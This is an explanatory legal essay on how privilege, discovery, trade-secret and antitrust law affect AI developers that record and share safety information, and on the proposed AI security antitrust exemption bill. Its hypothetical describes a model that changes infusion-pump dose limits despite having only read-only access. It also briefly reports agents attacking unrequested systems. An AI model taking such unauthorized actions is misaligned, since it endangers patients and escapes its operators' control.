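# Legal privilege, safe harbors and antitrust law in the sharing of AI safety information

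## How the law treats a company's records of its own failures

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems usually learn how those systems fail before anyone else does. Safety information is what a developer knows about its systems' failures, near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not), vulnerabilities, dangerous capabilities and test results. Rivals may be about to repeat a developer's mistakes, and regulators, customers and injured people have their own reasons for wanting this information.

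Three bodies of law may discourage a developer from recording its own failures or telling others about them. Discovery rules let the other side in a lawsuit demand the company's internal documents, trade secret law rewards secrecy, and competition law makes companies wary of talking to rivals. Some people want a statute that shields safety information. Others think official guidance under existing law would be enough, and a third group would require developers to disclose the information without any new legal protection. All three proposals start from how existing law, chiefly US law, treats an ordinary internal report.

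In a hypothetical case, a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) sells a model that hospitals use to look after equipment. The model raises the dose limits on forty infusion pumps at a hospital that had given it read-only access. A nurse notices before any of the pumps are used. After two days studying the logs, an engineer at the developer writes a four-page report that describes the faulty permission check, mentions that a colleague had warned of it in the spring, and recommends holding back the next release. The engineer posts the report in a channel on Slack, a workplace chat platform, and copies in a company lawyer. Seven months later, the same fault injures a patient at another hospital.

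### Who could obtain the report

After the patient sues, the case moves to discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reprinted in Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues' *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)* (2026), a party may obtain any nonprivileged information that is relevant to a claim or defense and proportional to the needs of the case. Proportionality depends on factors such as the money at stake, each side's access to the information and the burden of producing it. A party may have to hand over a document even if a court would not admit it at trial.

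The developer does not have to volunteer the report, because the automatic disclosures at the start of a case cover only material that a party may use to support its own position. But the patient's lawyers can ask under Rule 34 for all documents about unauthorized changes to pump settings, and the developer then has 30 days to respond. They can also question the engineer under oath and subpoena outsiders who hold copies. AI developers already face injury suits. *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026) reported 30 new suits over a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in addition to seven earlier ones in the same federal court in California.

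Many agencies can demand a company's records by summons or subpoena without suing first. Such a demand led to the leading case on corporate privilege, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Upjohn, a drug company, discovered that a foreign subsidiary had paid foreign officials to win business. In March 1976 it voluntarily reported some of the payments to the Securities and Exchange Commission and gave a copy of the report to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS immediately began an investigation, and in November it demanded all the files from the company's internal inquiry. A developer that told a health regulator about the pumps could face a similar demand for all the records behind its notice.

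A rival that wants a company's internal records needs a lawsuit of its own. Apple is suing OpenAI, which it accuses of using former employees to obtain secret information. In October 2026 a California judge granted Apple selected OpenAI documents and testimony from OpenAI employees, according to AppleInsider's *Apple will get access to select OpenAI documents, judge rules* (2026). Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case* adds that OpenAI must produce some of the material on a faster timetable. But in another case, a Texas court refused to let OpenAI see a settlement between Apple and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI because it was irrelevant to the claims against OpenAI, as Law360 reported in *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*. The rival's claim must also survive dismissal. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* describes a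 suit that was dismissed because the amended complaint still did not plausibly allege that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used xAI's confidential information. A competitor that merely suspected the pump report existed would be unlikely to obtain it by suing.

Journalists have no right to discovery in other people's cases, but they can read the documents that parties file in court unless a judge seals them. In the Tumbler Ridge suits, a federal judge refused to keep ChatGPT conversations linked to the shooting confidential and ordered their release with most redactions removed, as The News International reported in *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). A judge might be more willing to seal an engineer's technical report than chat records, but the report could reach newspapers the same way. If a government agency holds a copy, a reporter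 can also request it under a public-records law, subject to that law's exemptions.

The developer can delete the report only while no lawsuit is in prospect. In a 2025 opinion, the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana applied a definition of spoliation (destroying or failing to keep evidence) that covers "pending or reasonably foreseeable litigation", so the duty to preserve evidence can begin before anyone sues. The patient's injury would plainly trigger that duty, though lawyers could dispute whether a near miss that hurt nobody would. Rule 37(e) sets the consequences when a party fails to take reasonable steps to keep electronic records and nobody can restore or replace them. If the loss harms the other side, the court may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm. It may impose severe sanctions, such as telling jurors to presume that the lost material was unfavorable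 or entering judgment against the party, only if it finds that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence.

These duties extend to the data that AI products generate. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles discovery disputes in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, set a separate conference and further briefing on OpenAI's deletion of output logs (Wang, 2025). Authors and news publishers brought that litigation. Rule 37(e) does not require anyone to write a report, however, so a developer that fears lawsuits can lawfully avoid the problem by not writing down its analysis.

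### Attorney-client privilege and work product

Attorney-client privilege keeps some communications about legal advice out of evidence. *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Stein, 2026), a ruling by the district judge above Wang, restated the conditions. The communication must be between client and attorney, they must intend it to be confidential and keep it so, and its purpose must be to obtain or provide legal advice.

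The engineer's post fails the last condition because it went to a lawyer without asking the lawyer anything. In October 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over most of a disputed set of internal messages and emails, some of them about deleting books taken from a pirate library. She found that they did not qualify as legal advice, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025). MLex's *OpenAI must produce Slack messages about deleting Library Genesis, US judge says* (2025) notes that many of the Slack messages did not request legal advice.

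Suppose instead that the developer's general counsel had asked the engineer for a confidential account so that the lawyers could advise on liability. *Upjohn* covers such an account. The appeals court had limited the privilege to a "control group" of senior people who would act on the legal advice. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that test because middle- and lower-level employees often hold the information a lawyer needs, and it held that the managers' answers to the lawyers' questionnaire were privileged. It also found the test unpredictable, and said an uncertain privilege "is little better than no privilege at all". Some uncertainty remains because *Upjohn* does not apply everywhere. Under Rule 501, in the same editors' *Article V. Privileges (Rules 501-502)* (2026), state law governs privilege in a federal civil case when it supplies the rule for deciding the claim, as it does for most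 personal injury claims. Some states do not follow *Upjohn*, including Illinois, which still uses the control-group test.

Facts are never privileged, so the patient's lawyers could ask the engineer what the permission check did that night and when the colleague gave the warning, and they could demand the logs. They could not ask what the engineer told the general counsel. In *Upjohn*, the company gave the IRS a list of the employees its lawyers had questioned, and the IRS had already interviewed about 25 of them. The Court accepted that getting the lawyers' notes would be more convenient for the government, but did not think that was a good enough reason to hand them over. It reasoned that the privilege leaves an opponent no worse off than if the client had never talked to the lawyer. That is right in principle, but a plaintiff who has never seen the report may not know to ask about the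 colleague.

Litigants on both sides misread the rule that privilege protects communications but not the underlying facts. McGuireWoods' *Upjohn's Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025) discusses a former deputy sheriff in Colorado who cited the rule to seek the notes of a county lawyer who had investigated her disability claim. A privileged document stays privileged even if it contains facts, so the opponent has to get those facts from another source. OpenAI's lawyers made the opposite mistake when they told a witness not to answer a question about nonprivileged facts, an instruction that Stein called improper.

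Most internal investigations serve engineering and business purposes as well as legal ones. In a 2014 decision about the contractor Kellogg Brown & Root, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the privilege applies as long as legal advice was "one of the significant purposes" of the investigation (quoted by the law firm WilmerHale). The appeals court that covers California, where many AI developers are based, requires legal advice to be the primary purpose, which is harder to show when the investigation is also meant to help fix the software.

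The work-product doctrine protects material prepared because litigation is expected, even if no lawyer wrote it. This protection is weaker than attorney-client privilege, because Rule 26(b)(3) lets an opponent obtain the material by showing a substantial need for it and no way to get the equivalent without undue hardship. Even then, the court must protect the lawyers' opinions and theories. *Upjohn* requires a far stronger showing for lawyers' notes of what witnesses told them.

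The most instructive case for the engineer's report is one in which a federal court in 2020 ordered the bank Capital One to produce a report on a data breach, which the security firm Mandiant had prepared for the bank's outside lawyers. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the court considered whether Mandiant would have written the report in substantially similar form without the prospect of a lawsuit. Mandiant already had a standing contract for some of the same services. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell adds that Capital One paid from a "business critical" fund and only later reclassified the expense as legal, and that the court treated the bank's sharing of the report with auditors and regulators as evidence of why it wanted one. However, the magistrate judge refused to compel materials related to the report, according to JD Supra's *Magistrate Judge Finds Data Breach Investigation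 Report Not Privileged*. In an earlier case about the credit bureau Experian, a similar report stayed protected, partly because the company first hired outside lawyers, who then hired the consultant, according to another commentary on JD Supra.

The engineer's report would be harder to protect from disclosure than Mandiant's, because no lawyer commissioned it and a developer with a sound safety program would write one after every incident, whether or not a lawsuit was likely. The more routine a review is, the weaker its claim to work-product protection. Some companies have asked courts for a separate "self-critical analysis" privilege for candid reviews of their own failures, but most US courts reject or limit it. Privilege is narrower still in the European Commission's competition law investigations, where it does not cover a company's communications with its in-house lawyers.

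### Showing the report to someone else

If the lawyers did commission the report and it is privileged, the developer could waive the privilege by sharing the report to warn others. Waiver is the loss of a privilege, usually by showing the protected material to an outsider. Under the traditional rule, as Emery's *The Death of Selective Waiver* describes it, a company that waives privilege toward one adversary generally waives it toward all of them on that subject. In 1978 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, made an exception called selective waiver, which lets a company show privileged material to an investigating agency and still withhold it from private litigants. Most other appeals courts have declined to adopt it.

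Rule 502(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence limits how much protection a company loses when it waives privilege by giving a document to a federal agency. The waiver extends to documents the company kept back only if the waiver was intentional, the disclosed and withheld documents concern the same subject, and fairness requires a court to consider them together. The disclosed document still loses its protection. The rule also covers only disclosures made in a federal proceeding or to a federal office or agency, so it would not help a developer that gave a document to a British government institute, a private testing firm or a rival.

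A nondisclosure agreement does not solve the problem either. The federal Evidence Rules Committee, which proposed Rule 502, took the view that confidentiality agreements cannot bind non-parties without a court order. An outside tester that leaked the report would breach the contract, but the patient never signed it and can argue that the developer gave up confidentiality. Under Rule 502(d), a federal judge can order that a disclosure waives nothing, but only if the disclosure is connected with a lawsuit already before that court, so the rule does not help a developer who wants to warn a competitor in the week of the near miss.

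A company can often keep its privilege when it shows privileged material to a consultant who helps its lawyers give advice, or to another company with a common legal interest, though courts tend to find a waiver when the shared interest is only commercial. Work-product protection is harder to lose than privilege, because most courts treat it as waived only when the company shows the material to an adversary or to somebody likely to pass it to one.

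Sharing bare facts is safer. In 2024 OpenAI told the authors suing it that it had deleted two datasets of pirated books "due to non-use". It later claimed that all its reasons for the deletion were privileged. Wang ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI had waived privilege over its communications about the deletion, but Stein set that ruling aside in February 2026. He held that the statement about non-use revealed no legal advice and so could not waive privilege. By the same reasoning, the developer could tell a rival exactly how the permission check fails and keep its lawyers' analysis private. But the warning would be a new document, and the patient's lawyers could ask for it. The two judges' disagreement on the same record also suggests that it is hard for a company to predict whether a statement will waive privilege.

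A company can also waive privilege through the defense it raises. Stein held that OpenAI had not waived privilege by denying that it willfully infringed copyright, but would have by asserting a good-faith belief that its conduct was lawful. If a developer defended the release by telling the patient's jury that its lawyers had approved it, the developer would waive privilege over what the lawyers said.

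### Trade secrets and competition law

A trade secret is information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The report's description of the permission system might qualify. If so, the developer would have a claim against people who take or misuse the information, but no general right to withhold it in a lawsuit. Under Rule 26(c), a court may limit how a trade secret is revealed, and in practice it often lets only the other side's outside lawyers see it. A nondisclosure agreement does help here, because information shared in confidence can remain a trade secret. The developer would lose that protection by publishing the information.

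Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US competition statute of 1890, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A developer that delays a release on its own does not violate it, because it covers only agreements. Some agreements between rivals, such as price fixing, are unlawful under the per se rule, which requires no proof of their effects. Courts judge most others by the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The Justice Department can bring civil or criminal cases. Anyone whose business or property suffers from a violation can also sue for three times the loss (treble damages) plus legal fees. European Union law has a similar ban on restrictive agreements, but private claimants there recover only their actual loss.

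Sending four rivals a technical warning about permission checks is very different from fixing prices. But if all five companies then agreed to keep their hospital products off the market until each had a repair, a customer could allege that they had agreed to restrict supply. In *Upjohn*, the U.S. Supreme Court used the Sherman Act to illustrate why companies need candid legal advice. It quoted an earlier opinion that conduct the Act forbids is "often difficult to distinguish" from acceptable business conduct.

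### Four kinds of remedy

People often confuse four legal devices for protecting safety information, though each removes a different barrier. The table shows how each applies to the pump report.

| Remedy | Barrier it removes | What it leaves in place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Privilege for a document | The patient's lawyers cannot obtain the report or put it in evidence. | They can still question the engineer, obtain the logs and win damages. |
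| Immunity for a person or firm | The engineer or the developer escapes a defined penalty or claim. | The report remains open to discovery in any case that the immunity does not cover. |
| Exemption from competition law | Rivals can exchange the report, or agree on a defined response, without liability under Section 1. | The patient can still sue, and sharing may still waive privilege. |
| Exemption from public-records requests | An agency that holds a copy can refuse to give it to a journalist. | The patient can demand the developer's own copy, and the agency can act on what it reads. |

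The protection a statutory immunity gives depends on its wording. A law that protects a developer from liability "for sharing" safety information might defeat a claim by the first hospital that the developer had breached its confidence, but it would not necessarily block the injured patient's claim, which is about the pump. An exemption from competition law, without other protections, could make discovery worse for the developer, because four rivals would hold copies and the patient's lawyers could subpoena each of them. A developer may also keep quiet because the report would help a competitor build a better product, and none of the four devices removes that reason.

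## The case for a statutory shield

People who want Congress to protect the sharing of safety information have concentrated on antitrust law rather than on suits by injured people. Their main proposal is the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, which Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced on July 23, 2026. Tim Schnabel, president of the Law Reform Institute, and the antitrust scholar Dan Crane defended the bill the next month in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, published by Just Security. Both have a stake in the bill, since they developed their own proposal through the institute in 2025, and the institute later advised the sponsors' offices and endorsed the bill.

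### Why company lawyers refuse

Schnabel and Crane start from the fact that what one developer discovers often applies to other developers' models too. In the pump case, four rivals may have built the same faulty permission check, and the engineer could protect their customers fastest by calling the people who do the same job there.

Schnabel and Crane argue that company lawyers seldom allow such calls. Whether an exchange between rivals is lawful depends heavily on its facts, so a lawyer needs time to review it, and a busy researcher may drop the idea rather than wait. Startups have fewer lawyers to ask. Lawyers also have a reason to refuse, because only approving the call puts the company at risk under the Sherman Act, with a possible suit for treble damages.

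Supporters' evidence that antitrust fears stop AI developers from sharing safety warnings is suggestive but thin. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all asked for government action on the problem, and employees of leading developers complain off the record about their lawyers' caution. The Institute for Law & AI predicted in 2024 that risk-averse legal teams would block most contact between ordinary staff at rival companies. But the developers would benefit from an exemption, nobody can check off-the-record remarks, and none of this shows how many warnings were withheld. The Just Security article also concedes that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may keep companies apart, though it calls antitrust fears a central factor.

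Federal agencies could reduce the uncertainty by explaining what they consider lawful. But at the end of 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. A company can still ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a proposed arrangement, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. Schnabel and Crane say these often take months, which is too slow for a flaw that attackers could exploit within a week.

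They would welcome new guidance, but they think it cannot be enough, because a federal agency's guidance covers only its own enforcement. Only a statute can stop a customer from suing for treble damages or a state from enforcing its own competition law. The risk of private suits is real. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in *Buist v. Anthropic*, alleging an unlawful agreement to slow AI development, as Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

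Schnabel and Crane take their model from CISA 2015, the US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. Congress passed it 20 months after the agencies had issued reassuring guidance on the same subject. They admit that its antitrust provisions may have changed little about what was lawful, but they think the Act "dramatically improved clarity and certainty", and they want the same for AI.

### What rivals will not discuss about distillation

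Their most specific evidence concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. Senator Adam Schiff's office says in its one-page summary of the bill, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, that Anthropic caught Chinese labs using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

Distillation costs the original developer money and can also spread dangerous abilities. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can monitor requests and block attempts at misuse. Many Chinese labs instead release their models as open weights, which anyone can download and alter. A distilled copy also does not reliably keep the original model's safeguards.

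No single developer can see a whole campaign, because a lab that loses its accounts at one company can open new ones at another. According to the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, companies could usefully compare account details, network origins, patterns of behavior, and prompts scrambled so they can be matched without revealing the text.

Chris Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In testimony that Just Security quotes, he said that US models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and that distillation had helped cut the lead to four to six months. He said that antitrust law had made the members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it".

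This is better evidence than the off-the-record complaints, because a named official described a particular conversation that the largest developers have avoided. But it shows only how the members' lawyers read the law, and a court might read it differently. The two subjects carry different risks, since comparing the signs of a fraudulent account is close to ordinary security work, whereas a joint decision about whom to cut off could look like a boycott. Meserole's members would also gain commercially from an exemption that helped them stop cheap copies of their products.

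### Agreements to delay a model

Schnabel and Crane also want companies to be able to agree to delay model releases. Anthropic first released Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, only to selected partners, who used it to strengthen their defenses. OpenAI did much the same with GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A restricted release gives distillers less to work with, but it achieves little if a competitor releases a comparable model to the public the same month. Companies might also want to give the government more time to test new models than the 30 days that a recent executive order requests, but a company that did so alone would fall behind the others.

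Joint delays face a more serious legal obstacle than technical warnings do. Companies that agree to hold back products are restricting output, which a court might condemn under the per se rule. Schnabel and Crane expect safety arguments to do badly even under the rule of reason, because that test is about competition. Felstead also warned that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). A statute would therefore mostly clarify existing law on technical warnings, but it would probably have to change the law to permit joint delays.

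Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known request for such a change in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that safety work needed time to catch up. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that developers in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. He wrote that some of the coordination between companies would be "legally challenging" and need government support.

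According to Stan, the essay said that government mediation would help and that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver. "Waiver" here means permission under competition law, not the loss of a legal privilege. Two days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not intend to wait for an exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

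This episode both supports and weakens Schnabel and Crane's argument. Antitrust law had not stopped the three companies from talking, although executives can take legal risks that an engineer cannot. But the consumers filed *Buist* within days, and they cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. A lawyer at another developer could reasonably conclude that even asking for permission is risky.

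Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) set out principles for a federal law, including speed limits on AI that improves itself. If Congress imposed such limits on every developer, the companies would have less need to agree on them among themselves.

### The bill clause by clause

The bill's protection depends on a list of six "covered artificial intelligence security risks". Each is the potential for AI, at any stage from development to release, to do one of the following:

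- be stolen, distilled, weaponized, trained, developed or deployed by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or by an entity that one of them owns, controls or directs, in a way that seriously threatens national security;
- substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon;
- disrupt critical infrastructure, or cause a loss of control over it, with a significant effect on security or on national public health or safety reasonably likely to follow;
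- substantially reduce the ability of the people responsible for an AI system to oversee, contain or shut it down;
- improve AI autonomously in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the harms above;
- be vulnerable to unauthorized access that creates a substantial risk of those harms or that benefits one of the four countries.

The list covers catastrophes broadly, but whether it covers smaller events is open to argument. Forty infusion pumps at one hospital are unlikely to affect *national* public health. The developer's lawyers could argue instead that a model that changes settings despite having read-only access has escaped its operator's control, but they would have to decide whether the loss of control was "substantial". Even distillation can be hard to classify. Michael Kratsios, a White House official, has said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable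 model. To rely on the first item, US developers might have to show that the Chinese government controls or directs Moonshot. If the copied model were good at hacking, the item on weapons might be easier to use.

**Exchanging information.** Two or more "non-Federal entities", a term that includes companies, may exchange information or assistance about a covered risk. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff. The entities must act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of identifying, testing, preventing or otherwise dealing with the risk. They may still have other purposes if these account for no more than an "insubstantial part" of the action.

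That test could be hard to meet for distillation, the problem the sponsors talk about most. A developer that stops distillation protects its own revenue as well as national security. If a court treated protecting revenue as a separate purpose rather than a side effect, it would have to decide whether that purpose was insubstantial.

**Delaying a release.** Companies may also agree to delay or limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI, again solely to reduce covered risks. Before they start, they must give the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They do not need approval or have to wait after giving notice, and there is no limit on how long the delay may last.

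The bill exempts these notices from public-records requests and allows the government to use them only in deciding whether to seek an injunction and in pursuing one. These protections do not cover information that companies exchange with one another.

**Internal controls.** A company that receives information or assistance must use it for a covered security purpose and have reasonable controls that limit other uses, or it loses the exemption. For example, it might keep a rival's report away from its product and sales teams.

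**Exclusions.** The clause on exchanging information does not permit price fixing, dividing up markets, monopolization, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information. These exclusions do not apply to the clause on delays, probably because an agreement to withhold a product already resembles some of the excluded conduct. The exclusion of boycotts could affect efforts to stop distillation. Developers could tell each other which accounts looked fraudulent, but if they agreed to close them all, a plaintiff could call the agreement a boycott. They might then have to present it as a limit on the "use" of AI and notify the Justice Department first.

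**Burden of proof.** The exemption is an affirmative defense, so a company relying on it must prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and solely for the purpose the exemption covers. This guards against abuse, as Schnabel and Crane say, but it also weakens the certainty they want the statute to provide. A plaintiff can still sue, and if the companies' purpose is in dispute, the case may go through discovery before a judge decides whether the exemption applies. A company that cited its lawyers' advice to prove its good faith would risk waiving privilege over that advice.

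**Injunctions.** The Attorney General can ask a court to stop conduct that violates competition law. The exemption does not prevent an injunction if the companies fail to prove their purpose, or if the Attorney General shows that their actions would probably increase covered risks overall. For example, if five developers delayed a tool that hospitals needed to defend against hackers, the Attorney General could try to end the delay even if all five had acted in good faith.

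The bill also addresses the objection that federal guidance cannot bind the states. Its definition of antitrust laws comes from CISA 2015 and includes state antitrust laws that are consistent with the federal ones. The bill has no effect on European Union competition law, so a developer that sells in both markets would still need advice on EU law.

### Lawsuits and everyday harms

The bill does not address discovery or product liability, so it would not change the injured patient's rights in the pump case. The exemption might encourage the developer to share an existing report, but it would do little to reassure an engineer who is afraid to write one.

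It also leaves out most of the ways AI products hurt their users. Bad medical advice, discrimination, leaks of personal data and harmful conversations with distressed people would rarely qualify as covered risks. Companies could still share what they know about these failures when existing law allows it, but their lawyers would face the same uncertainty they face now.

To protect the report itself, Congress would have to create a privilege for AI safety analysis. Neither Schnabel and Crane nor the bill's sponsors request one. The argument for it would resemble theirs: an engineer who cannot predict who will read a report may not write it. To help in most injury suits, a federal privilege would have to expressly cover state-law claims. The closest model is the 2005 statute that protects hospitals' safety analysis. Such a privilege would take evidence away from injured people, which an antitrust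 exemption does not do.

### Supporters and progress in Congress

The sponsors present the bill mainly as a defense against China. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), an announcement from Senator Jim Banks's office, calls it a "narrowly tailored antitrust safe harbor" and puts Chinese espionage in its headline. Representatives Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, lead the effort in the House.

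*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists supporters ranging from trade associations to groups that campaign about catastrophic risks from AI. Google is the only frontier developer listed. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI argued that once companies can coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent". That argument holds even if antitrust law is not the real obstacle, because silence after an exemption would show that companies had other reasons. In Banks's announcement, Gale Slater of the think tank American Compass acknowledged that rivals who share information can harm competition, but judged that the exemption's drafting kept the danger small.

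Schiff and Banks had first tried to attach an exemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as legislation it must pass. The Congressional Record for July 13, 2026, prints their amendment, which "was ordered to lie on the table", meaning senators could take it up later. The amendment protected companies that exchanged information to coordinate a delay. Ten days later, the separate bill also protected the agreement to delay and added distillation to the item on theft by foreign countries. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defense legislation earlier in the year, but it later dropped out of the legislation.

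The separate bill is S. 5105 in the U.S. Senate and H.R. 9914 in the House. The Senate bill went to the Judiciary Committee with Banks as its only cosponsor, according to *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws* (2026) on the legislation tracker wtfvote.us. The Trump administration dismissed the companies' own requests for an exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In early December 2026, Congress was still working on the defense bill and had not enacted an antitrust exemption for AI developers.

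## The case for guidance under existing law

Many antitrust specialists think Congress should not write an exemption for AI. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of them whether rival AI companies would need special protection if they agreed that safety required them to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most respondents opposed an exemption, and the most common answer was that guidance from the federal agencies would help. The Chamber published no names or numbers, so the size of the majority is unclear.

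One respondent objected that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards and calling them safety measures. In a case that the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1988, for example, makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of the association's code. Another respondent preferred guidance because an agency can amend or withdraw it when the technology changes, whereas Congress might enact rules that soon become obsolete. One supporter of guidance, however, doubted that today's enforcers would do much better than Congress.

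The argument is easier to make for sharing safety information than for delaying products. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Nicholas Felstead (2025) thought developers could probably test each other's models, exchange incident reports and build models together for safety testing without serious antitrust trouble. If anyone sued, a court would probably apply the rule of reason and uphold most of this work. The engineer's report on the infusion pumps fits his description because it explains how a permission check fails and contains nothing about prices or customers.

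Felstead calls legislation the cleanest and most durable solution and sees merit in an exemption for sharing information, but he thinks the agencies could act sooner than a gridlocked Congress. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. He described several existing routes that offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

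### What developers already share

Developers have cooperated without an exemption for some time. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. The Forum has released few details of how the exchange works, so outsiders cannot tell how much the members share.

Later that year OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's models and published the results. They tested only public models. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggested that they may have avoided unreleased models for fear of antitrust scrutiny. Commercial secrecy would explain the choice equally well, because a company that tests a rival's unreleased model learns about the product before customers do.

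OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also begun exchanging information through the Forum to detect distillation, according to an April 2026 Bloomberg report cited by the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research group. They were unsure how much they could lawfully share. The report is hard to reconcile with Meserole's testimony that the Forum's members were wary of discussing even how to identify distillation, or with the statement in Just Security that US companies were not working together to stop it. Perhaps the companies compared signs of suspicious accounts but avoided discussing a joint response. If so, antitrust law limited the exchange but did not prevent it.

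Altman declined to wait for an exemption before slowing OpenAI's work. *Sam Altman: OpenAI won't wait for Congress to slow AI down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he distinguished "pacing" from stopping. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026), Lehane described OpenAI's work with the other two companies as an effort to "prioritize safety".

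All this shows what some companies' lawyers will accept, but a court may disagree. Madhavi Singh warned in ProMarket that Project Glasswing, Anthropic's closed group of Mythos partners, could violate antitrust law. She called for regulators to make sure it did not become a front for a cartel.

### The guidelines of 2000 and their withdrawal

From 2000 to 2024, companies could consult the Justice Department and FTC's *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*. The guidelines explained how the agencies would analyze joint projects, and they defined "safety zones" for projects the agencies would presume lawful. One zone covered companies that together held no more than 20% of each affected market. Another covered joint research when at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes.

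Felstead doubts that these limits would suit frontier developers, which are few and large. Another part of the guidelines would have been more useful to them. In it, the agencies said they would apply the rule of reason to a restriction that companies reasonably needed for a genuinely productive joint project, even if that kind of restriction might otherwise be unlawful per se.

The agencies withdrew the guidelines on December 11, 2024, without a replacement. They argued that the document relied on outdated policy statements and risked creating safe harbors with no basis in the antitrust statutes. Two FTC commissioners dissented. Melissa Holyoak warned that the withdrawal would leave businesses "grasping in the dark", and Andrew Ferguson, who has since become the FTC's chair, argued that companies need to know the commission's enforcement position.

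On February 23, 2026, the FTC under Chairman Ferguson joined the Justice Department in opening a public inquiry into new guidance. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, asked for more certainty about AI collaborations, including research ventures and joint work on standards and safety testing. ICLE wanted the agencies to restore the 20% zone and set a higher limit of 25% for joint research. It also proposed a safe harbor for pooled AI training data, provided an independent party ran the pool, the data was aggregated or anonymized, current commercial information was excluded, and others could get access on fair terms.

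Frontier developers would gain most from ICLE's request on cybersecurity, because it has no market-share limit. ICLE asked the agencies to confirm that companies of any size may exchange technical information about threats and defenses if they leave out commercial information. The agencies took a similar position in a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity. A faulty permission check could count as this kind of technical information, but a discovery that a model deceives its users might not.

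European companies already have firmer rules. Since July 2023, an EU regulation has exempted many joint research agreements between competitors with a combined market share of up to 25%. If their share later exceeds that limit, the exemption continues for two years. Because it is a regulation, national courts must also apply it in private suits. The largest AI developers might still exceed the limit.

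The agencies were still revising their guidelines in July 2026, when the Chamber asked its panel, for *The Prompt* (2026), what the guidelines should contain. Several respondents wanted safe harbors back, and one said it was "very helpful in counseling clients to have bright lines". The agencies do not appear to have published new guidelines by early December. People had been asking for a clear position on AI safety since at least 2024, when Tom Wheeler and Blair Levin called for one in Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety*. The critics are right that guidance can be slow, and the withdrawal shows that companies can also lose it suddenly.

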